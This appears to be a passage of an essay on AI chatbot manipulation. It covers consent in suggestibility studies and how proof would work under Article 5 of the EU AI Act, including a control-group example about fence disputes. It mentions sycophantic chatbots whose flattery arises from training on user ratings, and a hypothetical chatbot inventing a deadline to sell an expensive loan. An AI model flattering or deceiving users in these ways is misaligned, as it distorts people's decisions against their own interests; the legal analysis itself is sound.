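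Hiding the study's purpose is the hardest part to justify. Controls for demand characteristics work best when participants don't know the purpose, but they can't properly consent to the risk if they don't know that the conversation might make them more suggestible. For healthy adults and a half-hour conversation, most ethics committees would probably accept a vague description beforehand and a full explanation afterward. For months of chatbot use, or for patients, it would be better to tell participants the purpose and accept a less convincing result.

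### What would count as proof under the AI Act?

Anyone who accuses a company of manipulation under European law faces a similar problem of comparison. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause such harm.

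The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour, even if the company did not intend them to. It is less clear whether sycophancy counts as a "purposefully manipulative" technique when it arises from training on users' ratings rather than by design. A company that had measured the effect and kept it because it increased use would have a weaker defence.

Showing that people "would not otherwise have taken" the decision requires a control group, or some substitute for one. Suppose 1,000 people with a grievance about a fence use a flattering chatbot, and 100 of them sue their neighbours. Another 1,000 similar people use a more neutral one, and 40 of them sue. If the flattery didn't deter anyone from suing, it led to 60 of the 100 lawsuits, so there is a 60% chance that any one of those 100 people would not have sued without it. To decide whether it changed the decision of the man with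 the fence, a court would have to look at his messages and at what he had told his wife before he used the chatbot. But the article also refers to the behaviour of groups, so a regulator might be able to rely on the comparison between the two groups.

It may also matter whether people noticed the influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots persuade less when they disclose that they are trying to persuade. On average, participants agreed more strongly that their conversation partner was trying to influence them than that they could identify its strategies. People can therefore notice an attempt to influence them without knowing how it works, and Article 5 doesn't specify exactly how much they must miss before a technique counts as deceptive.

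A chatbot can breach the article without measurably raising anyone's suggestibility, and a measured rise isn't enough to establish a breach. A chatbot that invents a deadline to sell someone an expensive loan has deceived that person even if they are no more suggestible than usual. Making people's hands sink a little more readily in response to suggestion doesn't impair any decision. Evidence that people accept more false statements about a loan after talking to a chatbot, including statements from someone else, would be much closer to what the article requires.
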